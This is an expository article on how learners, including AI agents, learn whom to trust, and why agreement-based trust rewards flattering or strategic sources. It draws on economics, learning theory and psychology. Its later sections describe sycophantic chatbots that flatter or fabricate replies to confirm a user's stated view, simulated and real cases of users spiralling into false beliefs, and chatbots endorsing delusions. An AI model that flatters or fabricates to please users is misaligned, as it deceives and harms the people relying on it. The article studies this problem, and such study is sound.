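# Can an Agent That Learns Whom to Trust Withstand Flattering or Strategically Biased Sources?

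## How an agent learns whom to trust

Learning whom to trust means working out, from experience, how much weight to give each source of information. The learner may be a person, an AI system or a mathematical model of a reasoner. A source is anything whose reports the learner uses, such as a human rater, an adviser, a document or another AI agent. Computer scientists, statisticians, economists and philosophers have developed methods for this problem. It gets harder when a source adjusts its reports to what it thinks the learner believes or wants, because the learner may then mistake its own opinion for independent evidence.

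In the usual setting, the learner repeatedly faces the same kind of choice. Each round, it collects reports, combines them using a trust weight for each source (a number that sets how much that source's reports count), makes a decision and revises the weights. Ground truth is the actual state of the world or the actual value of each action. The learner may see it after every round, only in occasional checks called audits, or never.

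A purchasing assistant, for example, might be a program that places a company's weekly order with supplier A or supplier B based on the advice of ten reviewers, who score both suppliers out of ten. Supplier A's true score is 6 and supplier B's is 5. If the company inspects samples from both suppliers every week, the assistant always gets this ground truth. If the company pays for a laboratory test once a quarter, the assistant gets it sometimes. If the company never checks the products, the assistant has only the reviewers' scores.

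### Four ways for a report to be wrong

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write a report as a sum of truth, bias and noise. For the suppliers, reviewer $m$'s score for supplier $a$ in week $t$ is

$$r_{m,t}(a) = v(a) + b_m(a) + \varepsilon_{m,t}$$

where $v(a)$ is the supplier's true value, $b_m(a)$ is the reviewer's systematic bias and $\varepsilon_{m,t}$ is random noise that averages to zero.

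A careless reviewer who scores too high one week and too low the next adds only noise, which averaging more scores reduces. If each reviewer's noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent, the average of ten scores has a standard deviation of about 0.63. With ten scores a week for a year, it falls to about 0.09.

A reviewer whose brother-in-law works for supplier B, and who always gives B 2 extra points, has a fixed bias. A thousand more scores from this reviewer will not shrink it. But it stays put, so a few good looks at ground truth let the assistant measure the bias and subtract it. (A bias can also be contextual, present for some orders and absent for others, which makes it harder to pin down.)

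In Ghasemi and Crowley's model, a sycophantic source's bias is proportional to the learner's own policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each action. Suppose the assistant currently gives probability $p(a)$ to $a$ being the better supplier, and the sycophantic reviewer adds $4p(a)$ points to $a$'s score. If the assistant leans towards B with probability 0.8, the reviewer scores A at 6.8 and B at 8.2. If it leans towards A just as strongly, the scores are 9.2 and 5.8, although the suppliers are the same. This reviewer ranks B first whenever $p(B)$ exceeds 0.625. The assistant can't correct the bias by subtracting a constant, because the error changes with the assistant's opinion. The flattery sometimes favours the better supplier, which makes it harder to spot.

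A strategic source chooses its reports to change the learner's actions or its own influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, study forecasters who report whatever makes the learner most likely to pick them in the next round. The paper's real-world example is the election site FiveThirtyEight, which publicly scored pollsters in a way that tracked their influence on its forecasts. A strategic source will flatter if flattery serves its goal, and will report accurately for months if that serves it better. A source can therefore be both sycophantic and strategic, because sycophancy describes what the bias depends on and strategy describes why the source reports as it does.

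### Updating on a source's reliability

An agent can learn whom to trust by treating each source's reliability as unknown and updating its estimate with Bayes' rule. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two versions of this method, and the difference matters a great deal for flattery.

In the outcome-based version, the learner compares reports with what actually happened. Suppose each reviewer says which of two suppliers is better and is right with some unknown probability. The assistant can describe its uncertainty about that probability with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts. It might start at Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 2/3 and represents mild trust. Each correct recommendation adds one to the first count, and each wrong one adds one to the second.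 After eight right and two wrong, the assistant holds Beta(10, 3), with a mean of 10/13, or about 0.77. People can judge a pregnancy test in much the same way, because they eventually find out who was pregnant.

Often nobody finds out. The belief-based version then marks a report against what the learner already believes. This is less strange than it sounds: anyone who thinks less of a stranger for claiming that vaccines cause autism is doing it, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point to experiments in which lay people do something similar. In a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, the learner holds a probability $P$ that A is better and a distribution over the source's reliability $x$, with mean $\bar\tau$. When the source names A, the learner's new probability for A is

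$$P' = \frac{\bar\tau P}{\bar\tau P + (1-\bar\tau)(1-P)}$$

and the learner multiplies the weight on each possible reliability $x$ by

$$\frac{xP + (1-x)(1-P)}{\bar\tau P + (1-\bar\tau)(1-P)}.$$

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of A and its trust in a reviewer starts at Beta(2, 1). If the reviewer names A, the assistant's belief in A rises to 0.89 and its mean trust in the reviewer from 0.67 to 0.72. If the reviewer names B, belief in A drops to 0.67 and mean trust to 0.58. Trust changes even though no box has been opened, so a reviewer who merely echoes the assistant would gain the same increase in trust.

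Von Sydow and colleagues observe that the order of the reports also matters when trust is learned. If a learner's trust is fixed, hearing one report for A and then one for B returns it to its starting belief. The assistant in this example updates its trust, so its belief in A rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and then falls to 0.75. If it hears the same two reports in the opposite order, it ends at 0.74.

Another difficulty is that each model allows for only certain kinds of source. Merdes and colleagues compare Olsson's model with one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source either always reports the truth or answers at random. Olsson's model also allows for a systematic liar. In both models, the chance of a given report depends on the state of the world and the source's reliability but not on the learner's opinion, so neither can represent a sycophant.

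An agent can do badly if it ignores the possibility that a source is misleading. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that watches an expert's results and assumes they come from the best available action. If an adversarial expert mixes in enough misleading results, the learner becomes "confidently wrong" and keeps losing at a steady rate. The paper's remedy is for the learner to hold beliefs about the expert's behaviour as well as about the world. However, the paper assumes that the expert can only choose which real results to produce and cannot fabricate them, whereas a reviewer who types a number into a form can make it up.

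### Multiplicative weights

The other basic method makes no assumptions about how sources come to be right or wrong. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduce it with a gambler who, tired of losing at the races, divides each stake among friends who bet for him, according to how well they have been doing. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, point out that the simpler rule of following the majority can give the wrong answer every day.

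The learner gives every source a starting weight of 1. After each round it multiplies source $i$'s weight by a factor that depends on the source's loss $\ell_{i,t}$, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the source did:

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$$

The learner then divides each weight by the total so that the weights sum to 1. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much a mistake lowers a source's weight.

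Suppose the company inspects both suppliers' goods each week for three weeks and finds A's better every time. A reviewer's loss each week is 0 for naming A and 1 for naming B. With $\eta = 0.5$, each mistake multiplies a reviewer's weight by about 0.61. Reviewers 1 to 3 name A every week, reviewers 4 to 9 name B every week, and reviewer 10 names A, then B, then A.

| Combined share of trust | Start | After week 1 | After week 2 | After week 3 |
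|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers 1–3 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Reviewers 4–9 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Reviewer 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Within three weeks, three good reviewers outweigh six bad ones. If the assistant follows one reviewer each week, chosen at random in proportion to their weights that week, it can expect about 1.6 wrong orders over the three weeks. Following the best reviewer would have produced none, so the assistant's regret, which is the difference between the two, is about 1.6 orders.

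The two methods are closely related. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) presents the same update as a posterior distribution over sources, with losses treated as evidence. With $\eta = 0.5$, the assistant behaves like a Bayesian who is sure that exactly one reviewer is worth following and that this reviewer is right roughly 62% of the time.

Freund and Schapire proved that with $N$ sources over $T$ rounds, regret against the best single source grows no faster than the square root of $T \ln N$. The argument is short. The total weight shrinks roughly in step with the learner's own losses, so after $T$ rounds it is about $N e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the learner's total loss. It can never be smaller than the weight of the best source alone, which is $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$. Comparing the two, and allowing for the approximation, gives

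$$L - L_{\text{best}} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta T.$$

The first term comes from starting without knowing whom to trust, and the second from overreacting to single rounds. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\ln N / T}$ makes them equal, for a total of $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$. A tighter analysis lowers this bound to $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$, which *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) describes as the best possible when both $N$ and $T$ are large. For ten reviewers and a thousand orders, the tighter bound is about 34 more mistakes than the best reviewer makes. For a thousand reviewers, it is only about 59.

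This is a remarkably strong promise, because the proof uses no assumption about where the losses come from. Arora and colleagues stress that they may be correlated, adversarial or even dependent on the learner's current weights. The reviewers can collude and flatter as they please, and the assistant will still do nearly as well as the best of them. (If the best of them is bad, that is little comfort.)

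The learner needs to see the losses. The standard result assumes that it sees every source's loss after every round. A learner that sees only the loss of the source it followed can still have a guarantee, but a weaker one. Freeman and colleagues give a bound of order $\sqrt{TN \ln N}$ for that case. If a learner never sees the true losses and substitutes a score of its own, the guarantee applies only to that score.

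### Observed and latent regret

That gap calls for two separate measures. Let $a_t$ be the learner's choice in round $t$, $\hat r_t(a)$ the score that the reports give to action $a$, and $v_t(a)$ its true value. Then

$$\text{observed regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t(a_t)$$

$$\text{latent regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a_t).$$

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero on the scores it observes. Multiplicative weights is the standard example.

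Suppose the company stops inspecting, and the assistant scores each supplier by the reviewers' average. Four reviewers are truthful and six are sycophants of the kind above, who add $4p(a)$ points. If the assistant is certain of B, the average score is 6.0 for A and 7.4 for B. It orders from B every week, and its observed regret is zero. Its latent regret is one point a week, or 52 points a year. If it had started out certain of A, the same reviewers' averages would have been 8.4 for A and 5.0 for B, and both regrets would be zero. Observed regret is the same in both cases because it is calculated from the scores the reviewers gave, not the scores they would have given if the assistant had favored the other supplier.

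*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) explains that the right measure of regret depends on what is distorted. If someone tampers with the experts' predictions themselves, the learner incurs the altered losses, so regret should be measured on those. If the tampering affects only what the learner sees, regret should be measured on the original losses; this is latent regret. The company uses the goods, not the reviews, so it should care about latent regret.

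*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that suffers the true loss but sees only a distorted version of it. The paper shows that the learner's true regret exceeds the regret measured on the distorted losses by at most $2C$, where $C$ is the corruption budget, an upper limit on the total distortion. The gap therefore stays small if fake reviews arrive only in an occasional burst. But the six sycophants inflate B's average by 2.4 points every week, so their total distortion grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the gap that the bound permits.

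### Where AI systems meet the problem

Human ratings are the most familiar case. Developers train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and Ghasemi and Crowley argue that the usual methods treat those judgements as ground truth plus harmless noise. The data never include the model's true value to the rater. Retrieved documents raise the same difficulty, because a system that answers questions from web pages must decide how much to believe each page and seldom learns afterwards which one was right.

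Other AI agents are a growing third case, and designers have handled trust between them in different ways. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), language-model agents keep trust weights for one another that rise when a peer is correct and fall when it is wrong. They are instructed to follow the most trusted agents rather than the majority. This outcome-based trust works only where somebody can check the answers. The negotiating agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) have no correct answers to check against. When allowed to choose their own criteria, they judge each other mainly by consistency and willingness to compromise.

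## Why judging sources by agreement rewards flattery

Belief-based updating raises a learner's trust in sources that agree with it, which gives sources a reason to agree. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model newspapers that know their readers judge them this way. These newspapers slant the news towards what readers already believe, even if the readers want only the truth and reason without error.

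### A source that wants to look accurate

The model also applies to the purchasing assistant. One of the two suppliers is better, and the assistant gives probability $\theta$ (at least one half) to its being A. With probability $\lambda$, a reviewer is high quality, and always knows and names the better supplier. Otherwise the reviewer is ordinary, with private evidence that points to the better supplier with probability $\pi$, and can name either supplier. The model assumes that $\pi$ is greater than $\theta$, so even an ordinary reviewer knows more than the assistant. Reviewers know which type they are, but the assistant doesn't. Ordinary reviewers care only about their reputation, which is the probability the assistant gives to their being high quality, because their future income depends on it.

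Take $\theta = 0.7$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.75$, and suppose for now that ordinary reviewers are honest. The assistant expects a high-quality reviewer to name A with probability 0.7. It expects an ordinary one to name A with probability $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.6$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr(\text{high quality} \mid \text{names A}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.54$$

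$$\Pr(\text{high quality} \mid \text{names B}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.43.$$

The assistant is right to treat disagreement as a sign of a less accurate reviewer. Its belief in A is more likely right than wrong, so a reviewer who makes more errors will contradict it more often. But an ordinary reviewer whose evidence points to B will still name A, because naming A gives the reviewer a reputation of 0.54, naming B gives 0.43, and nobody will ever find out which was right.

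This can't go all the way. If ordinary reviewers always named A, only high-quality reviewers would ever name B, and naming B would become proof of quality. In equilibrium, ordinary reviewers suppress their evidence for B just often enough that both answers earn the same reputation. For that to happen, they must name A exactly as often as a high-quality reviewer would, which is with probability $\theta$. If $\sigma$ is the probability that an ordinary reviewer with evidence for B names A anyway, this gives

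$$\sigma = \frac{(2\theta - 1)(1-\pi)}{\theta(1-\pi) + (1-\theta)\pi}.$$

In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.25. (If nobody ever checks, other equilibria exist too, including one in which ordinary reviewers ignore their evidence altogether. This is the most informative one, and it is the only one that survives if there is even a tiny chance of a check.)

The assistant knows exactly how much slanting goes on, and its opinion of the reviewer stays at 0.5 whatever the reviewer writes, but it still gets worse information. If it follows an ordinary reviewer, it picks the better supplier 73.75% of the time instead of 75%. It would be right 70% of the time with no reviewer at all, so the slanting removes a quarter of the reviewer's benefit. When B is better, which is when the assistant most needs to be told, the ordinary reviewer's accuracy drops from 75% to about 56%.

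Sources flatter a more confident learner more. If the assistant's belief in A is 0.6, $\sigma$ is only 0.11. Better-informed sources slant less. The formula does not include the proportion of high-quality reviewers, so even a slim chance that a reviewer is excellent is enough to cause slanting.

No one in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model enjoys flattery. They show that when high-quality sources are rare, forcing the source to be honest would make it better off and leave the learner no worse off. The source can't commit to honesty by itself, because if the learner expected honesty, the source would again gain by slanting its reports. The model also offers another explanation for a well-known 1979 experiment that psychologists often cite as evidence that people like to have their beliefs confirmed. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that people rated studies of the death penalty as better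 done when the studies supported their own views. A Bayesian who was unsure about the quality of the studies would give the same ratings.

### Later checks and rival sources

Flattery becomes risky if the assistant may later learn the truth. Let $\mu$ be the probability that it does. A reviewer who turns out to be wrong can't be high quality, so their reputation falls to zero. If the reviewer turns out to be right, their reputation rises to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75)$, or about 0.57.

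Suppose a reviewer had no opinion about the suppliers before seeing evidence for B, and now thinks B is better with probability 0.75. If no check comes, naming A instead of B gains 0.11 in reputation. If a check does come, naming A cuts the chance of being right from 0.75 to 0.25, at an expected cost of about 0.29. If income is proportional to reputation, honesty pays when

$$\mu \times 0.29 > (1-\mu) \times 0.11,$$

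which means when the chance of a check is above roughly 28%. A reviewer who shares the assistant's initial 70% belief in A is harder to keep honest. The same evidence leaves that reviewer only 56% sure of B, and the threshold rises to about 61%. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that some such threshold below certainty always exists, and that below it slanting decreases steadily as checks become more likely.

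Rival sources can do the checking. In the paper's version, one outlet reports first, and its rivals then learn the truth and publish their own reports. An independent rival has its own reputation, which it protects best by printing the truth. Each additional rival makes it more likely that the learner reads a correction, and with enough rivals the first outlet stops slanting. This fails if one owner controls all the outlets and they share a single reputation. The later outlets then always confirm the first report, however many there are, because a contradiction would reveal that the owner's outlets aren't high quality.

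A divided audience can also keep a source honest. If half of an outlet's readers lean towards A and half towards B, any slant that impresses one half puts off the other, so the outlet does best to report what it knows. But the model has another equilibrium, in which each group reads its own outlet and each outlet slants its reports towards its readers' views. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

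The evidence fits the model but is limited. Weather forecasters, whose readers see the outcome the next day, are well calibrated. When they give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. The New York Times sports editors' football picks from 1994 to 2000 show no overall favouritism towards the two New York teams, which local readers might have enjoyed. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined competition among local television news stations in 58 American markets before the 2000 election. Each additional station with local news was associated with a more equal split of speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore, by about a third of a standard deviation. But equal time isn't the same as accuracy, and this measure doesn't show whether the unequal coverage leaned towards what local viewers believed.

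### Paying employees to agree with the boss

Inside a firm, the reward for agreement can be pay. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms that evaluate workers subjectively and finds that the need to motivate workers makes them conform.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design setting. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can produce a better one by working at it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only judge the employee's work by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate.

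Paying an employee for closeness to the boss's estimate does reward effort. Suppose the boss's estimate has a typical error of 2 points, and the employee's has a typical error of 3 points without effort and 1 point with it. If the errors are independent, the average squared gap between the two estimates is $4 + 9 = 13$ for a lazy employee and $4 + 1 = 5$ for a hard-working one. So the boss can get more work by paying for closeness, without seeing the truth. But an employee who finds out the boss's estimate can repeat it and reduce the gap to zero. The boss then learns nothing and still has a typical error of 2 points. Combining the boss's estimate with an honest, careful one would have reduced that error to about 0.9.

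The firm therefore has to trade off honest reports against effort. Prendergast shows that it may do best to drop incentive pay altogether, so that workers have no reason to distort their reports, even though it loses the effort that the pay was supposed to encourage. Conformity also tends to move decisions to the top of the organisation.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that this trade-off is avoidable because a well-designed contract can make the worker both put in the effort and report truthfully. If they are right, the payment rule causes the trade-off, and a firm that cannot observe the truth may still be able to get honest reports by changing how it pays.

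*Why Yes Men* raises the different objection that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last possible moment, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions very clear. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses too, who may treat disagreement from below as a sign of the manager's incompetence. The manager then has a reason to let everyone know what to say. This explanation is speculative, but it describes a case the formal model leaves out, in which the learner wants the flattery.

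### A learner with a small bias of its own

None of these results depends on a flaw in the learner. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) add a small flaw in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* and find that it can have very large effects.

Their learner faces a long series of factual questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election, and never sees the answers. Let $\omega$ be the truth on a given question. Let $r$ be the question's ideological valence, which is the answer that one political side would like to be true. The two are unrelated on average. With everything scaled to have a variance of 1, a source's report $s$ and the learner's own reasoning $x$ are

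$$s = \alpha\omega + \beta r + \text{noise}, \qquad x = a\omega + br + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the source's accuracy, meaning its correlation with the truth, and $\beta$ is its bias. The learner's own accuracy and bias are $a$ and $b$. The learner knows that its reasoning is noisy but is certain that $b$ is zero.

Over many questions, the learner finds out how strongly each source's reports correlate with its own reasoning. The true correlation is $a\alpha + b\beta$. The learner believes it has no bias, so it attributes all of this to the source's accuracy and divides by $a$:

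$$\hat\alpha = \frac{a\alpha + b\beta}{a} = \alpha + \frac{b}{a}\beta.$$

Suppose the learner does not observe the ideological valence, and its own accuracy and bias are both 0.1. A truthful source with an accuracy of 0.9 and no bias has a correlation of 0.09 with the learner's reasoning, so the learner correctly infers an accuracy of 0.9. Another source has zero accuracy and only the shared bias ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$). Its correlation with the learner's reasoning is 0.10, so the learner infers an accuracy of 1.0 and prefers this source to the truthful one.

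This happens because the learner divides by a small number. A learner that knows its own reasoning is weak expects even a perfect source to agree with it only slightly more often than chance, so it treats slight agreement as strong evidence. If the learner's own accuracy were 0.5 and its bias still 0.1, the useless source would appear to have an accuracy of just 0.2.

Without sources, this learner would hardly move from neutral on any question, because it knows that its reasoning is poor. With sources, it picks the one it trusts most and takes that source's reports at face value. Two learners with equal and opposite biases of 0.1 can disagree as much as the model allows if each has a source whose reports reflect only that learner's bias.

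Learners can also become overconfident. Suppose a source mixes truth and ideology in the same proportions as the learner's reasoning, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both about 0.71. Its correlation with the learner's reasoning is 0.14, which would imply an accuracy of 1.4, but accuracy is a correlation and cannot exceed 1. A learner willing to revise its opinion of itself concludes that its own reasoning must be better than it thought. If it can also see which answer each political side prefers, it comes to regard an unbiased source as slanted against it.

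Reading more widely can fix this, but it doesn't always. A learner that follows several sources gives most weight to whatever combination of them best matches its own reasoning. If the sources differ in their slant and have little random noise, the learner can combine them in a way that reproduces its own bias, even when one of them is perfectly accurate.

For example, suppose there are three noise-free sources with biases of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, and two learners with an accuracy of 0.1 and biases of 0.03 and −0.03. If each learner follows only one source, both choose the unbiased one and do not disagree. If they follow all three, their disagreement rises to about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learners' biases are instead 0.08 and −0.08, each chooses a biased source when following only one, and their disagreement is about 0.60. Following all three lowers it to about 0.39. These figures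 assume that the learners are no more confident in themselves than their data require. Reading widely helps learners who would otherwise have chosen a very bad source, but hurts those who would have chosen a good one.

Gentzkow and colleagues also reach the opposite conclusion from Gentzkow and Shapiro about competition. In their model, a single outlet facing equal numbers of readers with left and right biases chooses to be accurate and neutral. When many outlets can enter, some adopt exactly the bias that makes one group trust them most. Competition discourages flattery only if readers can recognise a rival's correction, and the two papers differ on whether they can. In the earlier model, rivals know the truth and readers know that they report it, so readers accept the correction. In the later one, readers never get conclusive evidence of the truth, and they judge the rival by the same biased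 standard as every other source.

The paper's results still hold if the learner, instead of being certain of its own neutrality, allows for a small bias in itself. But according to the paper, the learner must treat something as unbiased. Otherwise it could never tell an accurate source from a useless one, or from one that always reports the opposite of the truth.

### Agreement and confidence as substitutes for feedback

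People do seem to use agreement in this way. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) reports three experiments in which participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which box had more. They said how confident they were, heard a computer-controlled adviser's opinion and then gave a final answer. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

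Agreement is a reasonable guide if the adviser's errors are independent of the participant's. If the participant is right with probability $p$ and the adviser with probability $q$, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of trials and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%, so agreement gives some indication of accuracy. It is a better indication when weighted by confidence, because a disagreement should count against the adviser more when the participant is sure of the answer than when they are guessing. Weighting by confidence also lets people discover that an adviser is more accurate than they are, which counting agreements alone can't do.

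In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent. People were more influenced by the accurate advisers whether or not they got feedback. (Without feedback, the differences in how much trust they reported narrowly missed statistical significance.)

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Four advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants' stated trust followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. The inaccurate but agreeable adviser agreed with about 79% of their correct answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was weak evidence that the participant was wrong. Accuracy did have a small, borderline effect on how far participants changed their answers, perhaps because they had noticed which advisers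 disagreed with them when they felt sure. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but people still gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them.

The third experiment held accuracy and overall agreement constant and varied when the adviser agreed. One adviser tended to back correct answers that participants were confident about, while another tended to back correct answers that they were unsure about, which is more useful. With feedback, participants trusted the more useful adviser most. Without feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the one who backed their confident answers, although that adviser's lead over the more useful one wasn't statistically reliable.

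Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated what happens when many agents judge one another like this. Each agent repeatedly chose between two options, consulted another agent, revised its answer and updated its trust. When the agents had no prior leanings, their trust tracked skill quite well without feedback. In another simulation, two equally skilled groups started with opposite leanings. With frequent feedback, the agents came to trust both groups equally. As feedback became rarer and the evidence weaker, they increasingly trusted their own group. Adding a lot of noise to their perceptions broke up the groups, but mainly because the agents stopped trusting anybody.

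### Knowing who lies is not enough

If the problem is that people don't know which sources are reliable, telling them should help. *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, a study in the journal eLife, tested this. Its 204 main participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw whether they had won. Instead, one of three computer agents told them, and they knew how truthful each agent was. One always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time, and one only 50% of the time, which made its reports worthless.

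People learned most from the agent that never lied, but they also learned from the worthless one. In only one of the study's two experiments, they were about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after the worthless agent reported a win than after it reported a loss. Participants gave the machine credit when either of the lying agents reported a win, but there was no clear sign that they learned anything when those agents reported a loss. Good news about a choice flatters the person who made it, and when the source is unreliable, people can believe the good news and dismiss the bad.

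People tend to repeat their choices whatever the feedback, which may explain some of this pattern. The researchers found that this habit alone can look like a preference for good news, but it produced a smaller effect than the one they observed. Their models of an ideal Bayesian learner predicted a bias in the other direction.

Participants also gave more weight to reports that were more likely to be true, given what they had already learned about the machine. This is good reasoning. If a player believes that a machine pays out 75% of the time, and the agent that is truthful 75% of the time reports a win, the report is 90% likely to be true, while a report of a loss from the same agent is only 50% likely to be true. But the calculation starts from the player's own belief about the machine, so a player whose belief is wrong will doubt the reports that could correct it.

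## A single flattering source and a learner that suspects it

A flatterer's errors lean towards whatever the learner has just said. A learner can't tell this from how often the source lies, but if it knows which way the lies lean, it can try to allow for that. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated such a learner in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026). The learner is a chatbot user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule and whose only source is the chatbot. The paper responds to reports of people who became dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

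### One round by hand

The user is trying to settle a question with two possible answers. In the paper's example, a vaccine is either safe or dangerous, and in fact it is safe. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, sets out the four steps of each round:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.6, she says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
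2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines. Each is alarming with probability 2/5 if the vaccine is safe and 3/5 if it is dangerous. Otherwise it is reassuring.
3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot flatters: it gives the reply that most strengthens the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it is impartial, and truthfully reports one of the two headlines at random. (In this section $\pi$ is the rate of flattery, not the accuracy of a reviewer's evidence.)
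4. The user updates her belief.

Suppose she starts at 50% and happens to say "dangerous", and one headline is alarming and the other reassuring. An impartial bot is equally likely to report either, while a flattering one reports the alarming headline. A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so her belief that the vaccine is dangerous becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6.$$

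In the next round she will say "dangerous" with probability 0.6, which makes another alarming reply more likely.

If the user says "dangerous", she hears an alarming headline 40% of the time from an impartial bot, 64% of the time from a factual flatterer and 100% of the time from a fabricating one. The two flatterers differ because both available headlines are reassuring on 36% of days. On those days the factual bot has to report a reassuring headline because it cannot lie, while the fabricating bot makes up an alarming one.

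For a naive user, each alarming reply multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 and each reassuring reply divides them by 1.5. She falsely becomes 99% sure there is danger once she has heard 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones. An impartial bot is very unlikely to produce that surplus. It is much more likely with a fabricating bot that flatters 80% of the time ($\pi = 0.8$), because once her belief in danger passes 52.5%, the next reply is more likely to be alarming than reassuring. For a factual bot with the same $\pi$, that threshold is 76%. If $\pi$ is only 0.1, neither bot has such a threshold, and the replies favour the truth on average whatever she believes.

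An informed user knows that the bot may be flattering her but not how often. She starts out treating every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates her beliefs about the vaccine and the bot together. If she says "dangerous" to a fabricating bot, the average probability of an alarming reply is 0.8 if the vaccine is dangerous and 0.7 if it is safe. After such a reply, her belief in danger therefore rises only to $0.8/1.5$, or about 0.53, and her estimate of $\pi$ rises from 0.50 to 0.56. A fabricating bot never gives a reassuring reply when it is flattering her, so she counts such a reply in full, and her estimate of $\pi$ falls to 0.33.

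| After the user says "dangerous" | Naive user | Informed user, fabricating bot | Informed user, factual bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in danger after an alarming reply | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Belief in danger after a reassuring reply | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Estimated $\pi$ after an alarming reply | 0 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Estimated $\pi$ after a reassuring reply | 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

### A hundred rounds

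Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user ever became 99% sure that the vaccine was dangerous.

| | Fabricating bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Failures exceed the honest baseline at every $\pi$ above 0 and reach 50% at $\pi = 1$ | Fewer failures, but still above the baseline from $\pi = 0.1$ |
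| Informed user | Far fewer failures; above the baseline from $\pi = 0.1$ to 0.5, then declining | Above the baseline from $\pi = 0.2$; more failures than with the fabricating bot |

When $\pi$ is 1 and the bot can fabricate, its replies don't depend on the truth about the vaccine, so a naive user is as likely to drift towards the falsehood as towards the truth. Konigsberg re-ran the simulation with 50 rounds per conversation and found that 44.5% of naive users ended up deluded at $\pi = 0.8$ and 50.6% at $\pi = 1$.

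The researchers also tested whether flattery does more harm than plain falsehood by adding a bot that made up replies at the same rate but at random, regardless of what the user had said. Naive users failed less often with this bot than with the flattering one at every positive value of $\pi$. Informed users generally did too, but the random bot compared less favourably when most of the replies were false, because random falsehoods are harder to detect than flattery.

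There is some evidence of the same feedback in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the human. But these conversations had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often a flattering chatbot has this effect. They also don't show that the users were reasoning well, and the simulation's result was surprising because its simulated users were.

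### Occasional flattery and selected truths

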